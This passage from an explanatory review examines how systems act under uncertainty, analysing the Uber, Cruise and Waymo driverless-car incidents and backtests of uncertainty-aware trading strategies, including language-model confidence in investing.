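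Caution reduced measured progress only slightly in the recent planners. In SUPER-AD with its lane-keeping rule, using uncertainty lowered the progress score from 84.8 to 83.3. In Mimir, the Laplace distribution lowered it by less than a point. But tests with replayed traffic can't show all the drawbacks of caution, because a recorded driver behind the car won't brake or swerve when the car slows unexpectedly.

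False alarms are the larger gap. Filos and colleagues set the threshold for asking an expert by the share of dangerous cases it could miss, which can still lead to many needless requests. In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 28 per cent, which could be dangerous if a car braked hard at every alarm. Suppose one moment in 10,000 leads to a crash that braking would avert, and each hard brake has a 0.002 chance of causing a rear-end collision. Over 10,000 moments, catching 73 per cent of the crashes would prevent 0.73 collisions on average, while the false alarms would cause 5.6. Braking hard at every alarm would prevent more collisions than it caused only if the false-alarm rate were below about 3.7 per cent. At a higher rate, the car would need to respond to most alarms by slowing gently.

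## What do driverless cars on public roads do when they are unsure?

In a simulator, researchers can compare a car's uncertainty with what the car did next. They can rarely do this on public roads, because companies seldom publish the confidence their software computes or the thresholds it applies, though investigators publish many of the labels, predicted paths and braking times that a car recorded. If a car stops and asks for help, some measure of uncertainty probably crossed a threshold, but if it drives on, outsiders usually can't tell whether the software was confident or the threshold was too lax.

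### Tempe: a changing label and a one-second wait

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles an hour. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. It tracked her until the Volvo hit her at 39 miles an hour. She died at the scene. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

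Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The label usually determined the object's goal. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably be to follow the lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The table shows what the software recorded for the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
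|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the Volvo's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the Volvo's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
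| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Detects an emergency but holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow gently |

The Volvo had already lost a little speed by then, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

Whenever the label changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. A program that ignored the labels and extended her path from those positions would have predicted that she would walk in front of the car. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and 2.4 seconds later she was partly in the Volvo's lane. The left lane was 13.6 feet wide, so she was crossing it at between 5 and 6 feet a second, a brisk walk.

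The label "other" made matters worse because the software gave objects with this label no goal. It therefore predicted that they would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were in the car's path. This label gave the least information about how an object might move, so a cautious rule would have allowed for a wide range of movements.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even if it had done so consistently, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and could predict that they would cross only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians for long enough to measure their movement.

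The software passed on only its best guess, which is the weakness McAllister and colleagues described. Suppose it had instead passed on probabilities of 0.4 for vehicle, 0.3 for bicycle and 0.3 for other, and that the chances of such objects entering the Volvo's lane were 0.02, 0.05 and 0.3. The total chance of the object entering the lane would have been 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.11. That is far too high for a car to continue at full speed, even though the most likely label, vehicle, suggested little danger.

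Slowing down early would also have been easy. The Volvo was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at about 20 metres a second. Moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 67 metres.

The NTSB's table lists labels and paths without confidence values, so it doesn't show whether the software was unsure of each label or confident in one after another. Either way, the switching was a sign of uncertainty, like disagreement between the members of an ensemble. Uber could have programmed the car to slow down whenever a nearby object's label kept changing. But nobody can say how many false alarms this would have caused without knowing how often the labels of harmless objects also changed.

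The software had predicted a collision by 1.2 seconds before impact, but it still didn't brake. Uber had worried that false alarms would make its cars brake or swerve violently, so when the software detected an emergency, it held off for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but nothing alerted her that it had begun. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

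Kumari and colleagues' simulated racing car also waited before a handover, but only for 0.1 second. Uber's software waited a full second, during which the Volvo travelled about 19 metres. The software would then brake to its limit only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

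The Volvo was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the wait began. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the woman at about 17 miles an hour instead of 39. If Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up had still applied, it would have hit her at about 35. These rough estimates suggest that removing the wait alone would have achieved at most a small part of the possible reduction in speed.

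Braking can help even when it can't prevent a collision. In a more recent case, in January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle in Santa Monica, California. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports Waymo's account that the car slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. If so, braking removed about seven eighths of the car's kinetic energy.

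The NTSB accepted that a brief wait might be technically reasonable, since false alarms are normal in an experimental system. It objected to the combination of the wait, the policy of not braking just to make an impact less severe, and Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber feared would cause radar interference. In a British test that recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

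Uber later phased out the wait and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false emergencies. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself on a scene it already knew, so the result is better evidence that Uber fixed this fault than that the car would have handled a new scene.

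The operator was the main fallback. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on an earlier pass along the same road. Uber had stopped using a second operator about five months before the crash.

Research cited by the NTSB shows that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. As engineers improve the system, the person watching it is likely to become less attentive. The rule for deferring to that person depends on their error rate, so engineers have to measure it again as the system improves. An error rate estimated with an early prototype that needed frequent corrections would be too low for a later version that needed few.

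### San Francisco: a fallback based on a mistake

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour and stopped on top of her. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyze the root cause of the crash and released the analysis (Cruise, 2024). The robotaxi's software was designed to estimate what the car had hit in a collision, on which side and how severely, and to choose how to stop based on these estimates. If the front of the car hit a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. The software instead estimated that the pedestrian had hit the side of the car, and in that case it was programmed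 to pull over into the outermost lane.

The software located the impact using its tracking of objects just before contact. By then the front of the car was hiding most of the pedestrian from the lidar, the laser scanners that measure distance. Only one raised leg was in view, sticking out towards the next lane, so the tracking put her at the side of the car. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map also had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not classify it as a place to stop.

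Cruise's system handled uncertain labels more cautiously than Uber's. When choosing a response, it treated anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user, even if it couldn't identify it. Exponent concluded that the intermittent labelling of the pedestrian therefore did not affect what the car did after the collision. The software's mistake about her position did affect the car's response, and the software had no comparable safeguard against that kind of mistake.

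The software's confidence in a side impact is not public, and much of Exponent's description of the collision detector is redacted. But even high confidence might not have justified moving. Suppose that staying put and blocking traffic has a loss of 1, and driving with a person under the car has a loss of 1,000. The car should then move only if the probability of a person underneath is below about 0.001. If the software had been 95 per cent sure of a side impact, and a frontal impact would have left the pedestrian under the car, that probability would have been 0.05, about 50 times the threshold.

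The car picked up further evidence while it was moving. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. A front wheel spun 3.8 seconds after the impact because her body was resisting the car's motion. Two seconds later, a mismatch between the wheels' rotations put the car into a degraded mode, which brought it to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. The software never recognised that a person was underneath, and without the mismatch the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

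Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the Cruise car should have needed a person's permission to move again after the crash. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona had video and audio from the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have been an easy way to get a second look. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on.

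It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent's summary concludes that the collision may not have been avoidable. Koopman cites calculations in the body of the same analysis and writes that the car could have stopped if it had braked when she entered its lane. She was then 21.5 feet ahead, and the car was travelling at 18.4 miles an hour. To stop in that distance, it would have had to decelerate at about 5.2 metres per second squared if it braked at once, or about 6.9 if it braked after 0.2 second. Both rates are feasible on a dry road, so whether the car could have stopped depends on how fast its software and brakes could respond.

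Koopman also criticises what the car did earlier. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was right, but the higher speed left the car less room to respond when she came back. Almost two seconds before the other car hit her, the software had also predicted paths for her and that car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

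Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. Ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault before the crash. Cruise made its estimate of the collision rate after the crash, when its engineers knew what to look for, using past driving data and simulations.

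Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had ceased operations by then, so the update never had a long driverless trial on public roads.

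### What counts as a safe stop

Cruise designed the pullover to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue its trip. The term comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the definition requires only a stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. A car on a railway line may be stopped, but it would be much safer a few metres further on. In San Francisco, the car's first stop was far safer for the pedestrian than the pullover it then attempted.

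American rules gave companies little guidance on this choice when the first of these cars took to the road. In March 2018, an Arizona executive order required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition if their driving system failed. The order described this condition as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop. The NTSB found that the state had no process for checking these declarations, and Uber didn't have to make a declaration because its cars carried an operator. Federal guidance had listed the minimal risk condition as a safety topic since 2017, but companies were free to ignore it.

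A definition that begins with a failure also leaves out many situations in which a car should stop. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash. The car worked as Cruise had designed it, but it had wrongly estimated where the pedestrian was. A rule based on uncertainty would require the car to stop when its information isn't good enough to continue, even if no component has failed. The rule would also have to cover where and how the car stops, because the car uses the same sensors, maps and predictions to decide that.

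### Austin: asking a person

A driverless car that is unsure can stop where it is and ask a person for help. Waymo's cars do this through remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers the car's questions but does not steer it. In an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, the car correctly stopped and asked the right question, but the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Texas. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and state law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus, and the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver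 passed before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a sixth vehicle followed it. Nobody was hurt.

It isn't clear what prompted the car's question. Shepardson reports that it was the passing vehicles, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The NTSB also doesn't explain why the agent answered "No", or whether the software still detected the bus's signals when the car moved off. Its account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

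The incident does show why a system should be careful about treating a person's answer as final. Suppose a car gives a probability of 0.8 that a bus's signals are active, and that agents answer this question correctly 95 per cent of the time. After the answer "No", the probability is:

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.17

If passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should pass only when the probability that the signals are active is below about 0.01. After the first agent's "No", the probability is still above that, so the car should keep waiting and ask someone else. Even a second "No" would reduce it only to 0.011, assuming the two agents make mistakes independently. If both are looking at the same unclear video, the second answer should reduce it by less. A car that just obeys the first agent discards its own evidence, as Uber's software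 did when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

The behaviour of other drivers is also weak evidence. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, a trade magazine article, cites a survey that estimated about 39.3 million illegal school-bus passes in a year. In Austin, four drivers had wrongly passed the bus before the agent replied.

Remote assistance can't explain the whole problem. Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. According to Shepardson, Waymo attributed these partly to a software issue that let cars slow or stop for a school bus and then proceed. The company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. The January incident happened after that recall, and another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route, followed two days later.

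The count also depends on how violations are detected. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing the violation. He cites a rough estimate that Waymo's cars broke school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, but doesn't show the calculation. Waymo maintains that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. Both claims could be true, since a car can be safer than a human driver on ordinary roads and worse in one unusual situation.

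Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified in the US Senate that the company uses remote operators when a car meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle. School Bus Fleet also describes a report by Senator Edward Markey, who asked Waymo and six other companies how often their remote staff intervened, where they worked and what qualifications they had. All seven refused to say how often staff intervened. Only Waymo used staff overseas, and a substantial share of its remote workforce had no American driving licence. The delay between cars and staff varied widely between companies, and each company decided for itself how long a delay was unsafe.

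Outsiders can't work out how often the cars act on their own unless they know how often the cars request help. Outsiders also need the remote staff's error rate on real requests. If a fleet makes 10,000 requests a day and staff answer 99.5 per cent of them correctly, 50 answers a day are still wrong, and the harm they do depends on whether the questions concern parked vans or school buses. A licence requirement might help with questions about traffic law, but the agent in the Austin case was asked what the bus was doing, and nothing published about the case indicates that the agent didn't know the law.

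Making cars wait longer for a reliable answer also means they can block the road for longer. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car, and during a blackout in San Francisco hundreds of the company's cars stalled at junctions. A car stopped in front of a school bus can wait without obstructing anyone who is obeying the law, but one blocking an ambulance has to move quickly, so a single time limit for remote answers would suit neither case well.

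### Driving on

Some of Waymo's cars have also kept driving when they should have stopped. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November 2026, one of which covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo knew of no resulting collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States.

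The other recall concerns junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November. The case resembles the lost tracking history in Tempe, because in both an earlier observation was still relevant after the view changed. But it is unclear from Waymo's published explanation whether the software lost its record of the officer, misread the directions or failed to detect whatever the car hit.

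It is also not public how confident the cars were before they entered the closed lanes, although this determines which remedy could work. Suppose a car may enter a lane only if its software gives at least a 0.95 probability that the lane is open. If the software gives a closed lane a probability of 0.97, raising the threshold to 0.99 will stop the car, but it will also make the car hesitate more at open lanes. If the software gives the closed lane 0.9999, no practical threshold will help, and engineers have to improve the car's recognition of cones and barriers. The same car could make both kinds of mistake at different construction sites.

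The school-bus recall shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a remedy has worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the 2025 update had fixed the problem. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, most of the incidents happened after the remedy. The update may still have had some effect, because the number of cars, the distance they drove near schools and how closely people watched them may all have changed. A rate per encounter with a stopped bus would be more informative than a count. But the incidents show that the update left a dangerous fault in place.

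Keeping cars off freeways is a restriction that people set in advance, so it works even when the software is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. However, it also prevents freeway trips that the cars would have completed safely. A narrower restriction can prevent fewer safe trips. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused, Shepardson reports. Koopman suggests that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars, or used the online apps that track school buses to route its cars around them.

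## Does trading less on uncertain forecasts earn more?

A trader can measure how much caution loses more easily than a robotaxi company can, because market prices show what each skipped trade would have earned. Researchers can use the same forecasts to simulate trading on past prices with and without an uncertainty rule, then compare the results. In these backtests, dropping the least precise forecasts has usually raised the Sharpe ratio a little. The evidence for leaving the market altogether when a model seems unreliable is much weaker. Most of the gains are small compared with the error in the Sharpe ratios, and trading costs could remove some of them.

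### Choosing shares by the precision of the forecast

*Confident Risk Premiums and Investments using Machine Learning Uncertainties* (Allena, 2020) reports the longest test, which covers American shares from 1987 to 2016. A neural network forecasts each share's return, and the ordinary long-short portfolio buys the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and shorts the tenth with the lowest. Allena's "confident" portfolio keeps only the shares in these two groups that have large forecasts compared with their standard errors, which Allena estimates with a version of Monte Carlo dropout.

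He explains why this should help with two shares whose true expected returns differ by D. The trader buys the one with the higher forecast and sells the other short. If the forecasts have independent errors with standard deviation σ, then:

expected gain = D × [2Φ(D / (√2 σ)) − 1]

Here Φ(D / (√2 σ)) is the probability that the forecasts rank the two shares correctly. If D is 1 per cent and σ is 0.5 per cent, the expected gain is 0.84 per cent. If σ is 2 per cent, the trader often buys the wrong share and the expected gain falls to 0.28 per cent.

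The table gives the results with equal amounts in each share and with amounts in proportion to each company's market value.

| Portfolio | Monthly return, equal weights | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Monthly return, value weights | Sharpe ratio, value weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All extreme forecasts | 2.52% | 1.50 | 1.48% | 0.90 |
| Most confident | 3.61% | 1.75 | 2.21% | 1.09 |
| Least confident | 2.35% | 1.18 | 1.31% | 0.55 |

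With equal weights, the return rose by 43 per cent but the Sharpe ratio by only about a sixth. The confident portfolio holds fewer shares, so it is more volatile. From these figures, its annual volatility works out at about 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the ordinary portfolio.

Dividing a forecast by its standard error favours large forecasts as well as precise ones, so the confident portfolio might have earned more just by making bolder bets. Allena compared it with one portfolio that had the same average forecast and another that had the same number of shares, and it beat both. The driving experiments had no such control. When Allena replaced the standard errors with each share's own volatility, the resulting portfolio did worse than the ordinary one, so avoiding volatile shares can't explain the gain either.

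The method didn't significantly help a simple linear model. Allena's explanation is that a flexible network's errors come mostly from variance, meaning that slightly different training data would have produced a different forecast. A simple model has the wrong form for the problem, so its errors come more from bias, which a standard error doesn't measure.

The network's value-weighted portfolio earned 0.82 percentage points a month more than the linear model's among shares where the network's forecasts were most precise, but 1.2 points less where they were least precise. For shares with imprecise forecasts, a trader could therefore do better by using the linear model than by holding no position, although Allena didn't test that rule.

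Trading costs are a concern because the network's forecasts were most confident for small companies, whose shares usually cost more to trade. Allena reports that the gains remain after these costs. With the smallest companies excluded, the Sharpe ratio still rose from 0.99 to 1.22 with equal weights and from 0.85 to 1.00 with value weights.

Liao and colleagues developed two ways to estimate the standard errors of a neural network's forecasts. The first modifies a common method, retraining the model on many random resamples of the data, which takes too long for a neural network. They instead start from the already trained network and train it for a few more steps on each resample. The second uses a formula they derived from a simpler model. Under certain technical conditions, forecasts from a neural network and from a much simpler regression have the same distribution of errors in large samples,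 so the regression's standard error can be used for the network. The proof doesn't cover networks with far more parameters than observations.

They then gave these standard errors to the ambiguity-averse investor described earlier, who takes no position when the confidence interval includes zero. This investor's portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio than benchmarks that ignored the uncertainty.

Their second investor runs a fund that can't sell short and buys only shares with significantly positive forecasts. If the fund tested 3,000 shares separately at the 5 per cent level, and all had an expected return of zero, about 150 would pass by luck. Liao and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of mistakes among the shares selected. At a rate of 10 per cent, a fund that picks 200 shares should expect at most about 20 mistakes. The fund earned more than benchmarks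 that ignored uncertainty, with similar volatility.

Liu and colleagues (2026) sort shares by forecast as usual, but first adjust each forecast for its uncertainty, using recent forecast errors. In a simple version, one share has a forecast of 1.5 per cent with a margin of error of 1 point, and another has 1.2 per cent with a margin of 0.4 points. Subtracting the margins leaves 0.5 and 0.8 per cent, so the second share now ranks higher. Liu and colleagues report better portfolios on American shares, mainly because volatility fell. When Sanderink added their sorting rule to a different model on fewer than 100 shares, the Sharpe ratio rose only from 1.928 to 1.933.

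Uncertainty can also affect the long and short sides of a portfolio differently. *Machine Learning Classification and Portfolio Allocation* (Bai and Pukthuanthong, 2021) used classifiers to predict which shares would beat the others, and measured uncertainty from the predicted probabilities. Predictions were worse when uncertainty was high, which supports filtering out uncertain forecasts. But the uncertain shares also had lower returns, an effect that came from shares that had already done badly. Leaving them out should therefore help a trader who would have bought them and hurt one who would have sold them short. The paper's high Sharpe ratios, 1.67 with value weights and 3.35 with equal weights, are for ordinary long-short portfolios, so they don't show whether an uncertainty filter works.

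### Faster trading

Spears and colleagues tested ways to size positions in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on the interest rate for dollar deposits. Their networks predicted the next small price change for nine contracts. They used data from every American trading day of 2018 and tested on the last five months, retraining the networks before each month. The benchmark bought or sold one unit whenever the predicted change was at least 0.1 basis points (0.001 percentage points). The uncertainty-aware version used the same forecasts but set each position to the forecast divided by its variance.

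Trading less on uncertain forecasts raised the five-month Sharpe ratio by between 2.9 and 12.7 per cent across four versions of the network. It also beat sizing trades by recent market volatility by at least 11.3 per cent, so the networks' uncertainty estimates contained information that a simple volatility measure didn't.

The improvement varied from month to month. When the variance included both noise and model uncertainty, the new sizing did better than the benchmark in 11 of the 20 combinations of month and network, and tied in one. In October it did worse with all four networks. The clearest benefit may have been that results depended less on the dropout rate. Changing that rate sharply lowered the benchmark's Sharpe ratio but moved the uncertainty-aware ratios by less than 1.8 per cent. Sizing positions by model uncertainty alone worked poorly, because estimates close to zero sometimes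 led to unreasonably large positions.

None of these strategies earned enough to cover ordinary trading costs. All of them lost money once the cost reached 0.06 basis points per unit traded, and a trader who accepted the quoted prices would pay about 0.25 basis points, half the usual gap of 0.5 between the buying and selling price. Spears and colleagues suggest that the method is more useful to a firm that has to trade anyway, such as a market maker, which quotes prices to both buyers and sellers and could use the forecasts to adjust its quotes.

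Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Confidence*, report a much larger gain. Their program learns by trial and error to trade five American share indices, and they tested it on the last 70 per cent of each of four recessions between 1990 and 2020. One version also receives three uncertainty measures: how unusual the market data look, the variance across dropout passes, and whether four trend indicators agree. That version had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.50, compared with 0.23 without them.

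However, the third measure includes the predicted direction of the market as well as uncertainty. It is 1 when at least three indicators point up, −1 when at least three point down, and 0 otherwise, and the indicators use another model's price forecasts for the next three days. The directional information can't explain the whole gain, because versions with only one of the other two measures still had average Sharpe ratios of about 1.1. But a fair test of uncertainty would give the program only whether the indicators disagree.

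The results also don't show that holding back was profitable. On the Nasdaq index in the 2007–2009 recession, the program with all three measures gained 41.4 per cent, and its largest fall from a peak was 22.5 per cent. The program without them lost 0.3 per cent and never fell more than 0.6 per cent from a peak, so it can hardly have traded. In this case, the measures made the program take far more risk, and it profited from that risk. Li and colleagues report that it often took smaller positions when uncertainty was high, but not consistently.

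The reported results don't include trading costs or a comparison with simply holding the index. The test periods are also short. The 2020 recession lasted two months, so its test covers about six weeks, and the five indices moved so closely together that they provide little more information than one.

### A gate that cost more than it saved

Sanderink got the opposite result from a strategy that accounted for uncertainty. A model built from decision trees ranked up to 100 American shares linked to artificial intelligence by their expected returns over the next 20 trading days. From February 2016 to February 2025, the portfolio bought the top ten and sold short the bottom ten, paying 0.1 per cent for trading on each side. A second model estimated the uncertainty of each forecast by predicting how far the share's actual rank would be from its forecast rank.

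The obvious use of that estimate is to shrink the uncertain positions, but it was highest for the strongest forecasts, with a correlation of 0.616. Part of the reason is simple geometry. A share forecast to finish first out of 100 can be wrong by 99 places, while one forecast to finish in the middle can be wrong by only about 50. If p is the forecast rank as a fraction from 0 to 1 and the actual rank is random, the average error is:

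(p² + (1 − p)²) / 2

Uncertainty is 0.5 for the highest and lowest forecasts and 0.25 for those in the middle. Shrinking positions in proportion to their uncertainty therefore makes the largest cuts to positions with the most extreme forecasts, which produce most of a long-short portfolio's profit.

Allena's rule is less exposed to this problem because it compares the error with the size of the forecast, so a strong forecast can still pass when its error is large. In his data, high forecasts also tended to be more confident. Whether a trader should shrink uncertain positions can therefore depend on what the uncertainty estimate measures.

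Sanderink tried to avoid the problem with a mild cap, which reduced a position by 30 per cent only if the share was among the most uncertain 15 per cent that day. The final strategy combined this cap with smaller positions in volatile shares and a gate that could close the whole portfolio. The gate relied mainly on how well the model's recent forecasts had ranked the shares, and did not use the uncertainty estimates for individual shares.

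The table shows what each layer did. The holdout is the period from January 2024, which Sanderink set aside for a final test.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, full sample | Sharpe ratio, holdout | Largest loss in the 2024 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 2.730 | 1.650 | 7.4% |
| Gate only | 1.928 | −0.322 | 7.4% |
| Gate and volatility sizing | 1.886 | 0.375 | 8.4% |
| Gate, volatility sizing and uncertainty cap | 1.877 | 0.925 | 6.7% |

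The gate caused nearly all of the decline in performance. It lowered the full-sample Sharpe ratio by 0.8 and did not reduce the crisis loss. Adding the cap to the other two layers left the full-sample ratio almost unchanged and reduced the crisis loss from 8.4 to 6.7 per cent. These results are evidence against leaving the market when a model has done badly, and weak evidence for trimming the few most uncertain positions.

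Sanderink counts a day as good if the latest forecasts with known outcomes had ranked the shares better than chance. On that definition, 66 per cent of all days were good, and so were 80 per cent of the days when the gate was open. About half of the days when it was closed (47 per cent of the total) must then have been good too. (The paper calls the 80 per cent a precision for bad days, but its other figures fit only if it refers to good ones.)

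The gate also relied on past forecasts, since the outcome of a 20-day forecast is known only after 20 trading days. It scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, at recognising when those completed forecasts had been good, but only 0.52 for the same day's ranking, which the trader would act on.

A portfolio can also make a good profit when the overall ranking is poor, because the ranking score covers about 100 shares but the portfolio holds only 20 of them, and a few extreme picks can raise its return. In one month of the holdout, an ungated portfolio from the same model gained 64 per cent. A gate that was closed in such a month would miss a large part of the profit.

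Sanderink's gate did better than a common alternative, which closed when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in American shares, was unusually high. Sanderink's gate was right in seven of eight periods between 2018 and 2024, and the VIX gate in five. The VIX gate closed in three periods when the model was ranking shares well. But Sanderink judged each period by its average, so 2018 counts as a success although the gate was closed on 62 per cent of its days.

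Sanderink also tried eight other ways of reducing positions when uncertainty was high, and none clearly helped. The best left out shares whose forecasts were small compared with their noise, much as Allena does and as Liao and colleagues do. It raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.013, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.19 to 0.23. The test had only 15 months of data, so it can't rule out a gain as large as Allena found over 30 years.

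This contrary evidence has serious limits. It comes from a single-author preprint that covers at most 100 shares and includes no live trading. The ranking model also failed its acceptance test. Its median rank correlation with actual returns in the holdout was 0.017, below the 0.04 Sanderink required. The holdout Sharpe ratios in the table use only five complete months, and the crisis losses only three. A paper-trading run in spring 2026 lost 13.7 per cent over 15 days, but Sanderink doesn't count it as evidence because it was so short and had execution faults.

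Another problem is that Sanderink compiled the list of shares knowing which companies had become important in artificial intelligence, then applied it to the whole period from 2016. This may have inflated the profits and, with them, the cost of staying out of the market. A gate might have lost much less on a list that a trader could have drawn up in 2016.

### Confidence from language models

A language model can supply two kinds of confidence. The first comes from how it writes text, which is in small units called tokens, with a probability computed for each possible next one. If a trader asks whether a news story is good for a share, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the trader can use the 0.9 as a confidence. For the second kind, the trader can prompt the model to generate a confidence as part of its text, in words or as a number.

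Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) compared two ways of measuring a language model's confidence for investing. Using token probabilities raised the Sharpe ratio by about 20 per cent, while using the confidence stated in the model's answers gave no comparable gain. Traders who use language models therefore have a reason to prefer systems that provide token probabilities, which many commercial services hide or restrict.

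When a language model is backtested, its training text may include news written after the date of the simulated trade, a problem that other backtests largely avoid. The model can then be confident because that news revealed the outcome, so its confidence would look far more useful in the backtest than in live trading.

In the first Alpha Arena contest, in October and November 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. Each model had to attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to its trades. Nof1 reported that Qwen 3 usually gave the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and that this pattern held across runs and seemed unrelated to how well the models traded.

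The final ranking can't settle whether trading less on uncertain forecasts earns more, because it covers only six models trading for less than three weeks. Qwen 3, the most confident model, came first with a gain of about 22 per cent, and GPT-5, the least confident, came last with a loss of more than 60 per cent. To decide how much to stake, a trader needs to know whether the same model does better on the trades it rates at 0.9 than on those it rates at 0.6, and a model's average confidence doesn't show this.

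### Could luck explain the results?

A Sharpe ratio from a backtest is an estimate, and short records make it a very rough one. If monthly returns are independent and follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a monthly Sharpe ratio SR over n months is:

standard error ≈ √((1 + ½ SR²) / n)

Multiplying the standard error of the monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 gives the standard error of the annual ratio. For a strategy with a low Sharpe ratio, the annual standard error is close to one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 1 after one year, 0.45 after five and 0.18 after thirty.

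Rare large losses make the estimate worse. The probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2012 and Sanderink uses, allows for them. It gives the confidence that the true ratio is above a chosen benchmark SR₀:

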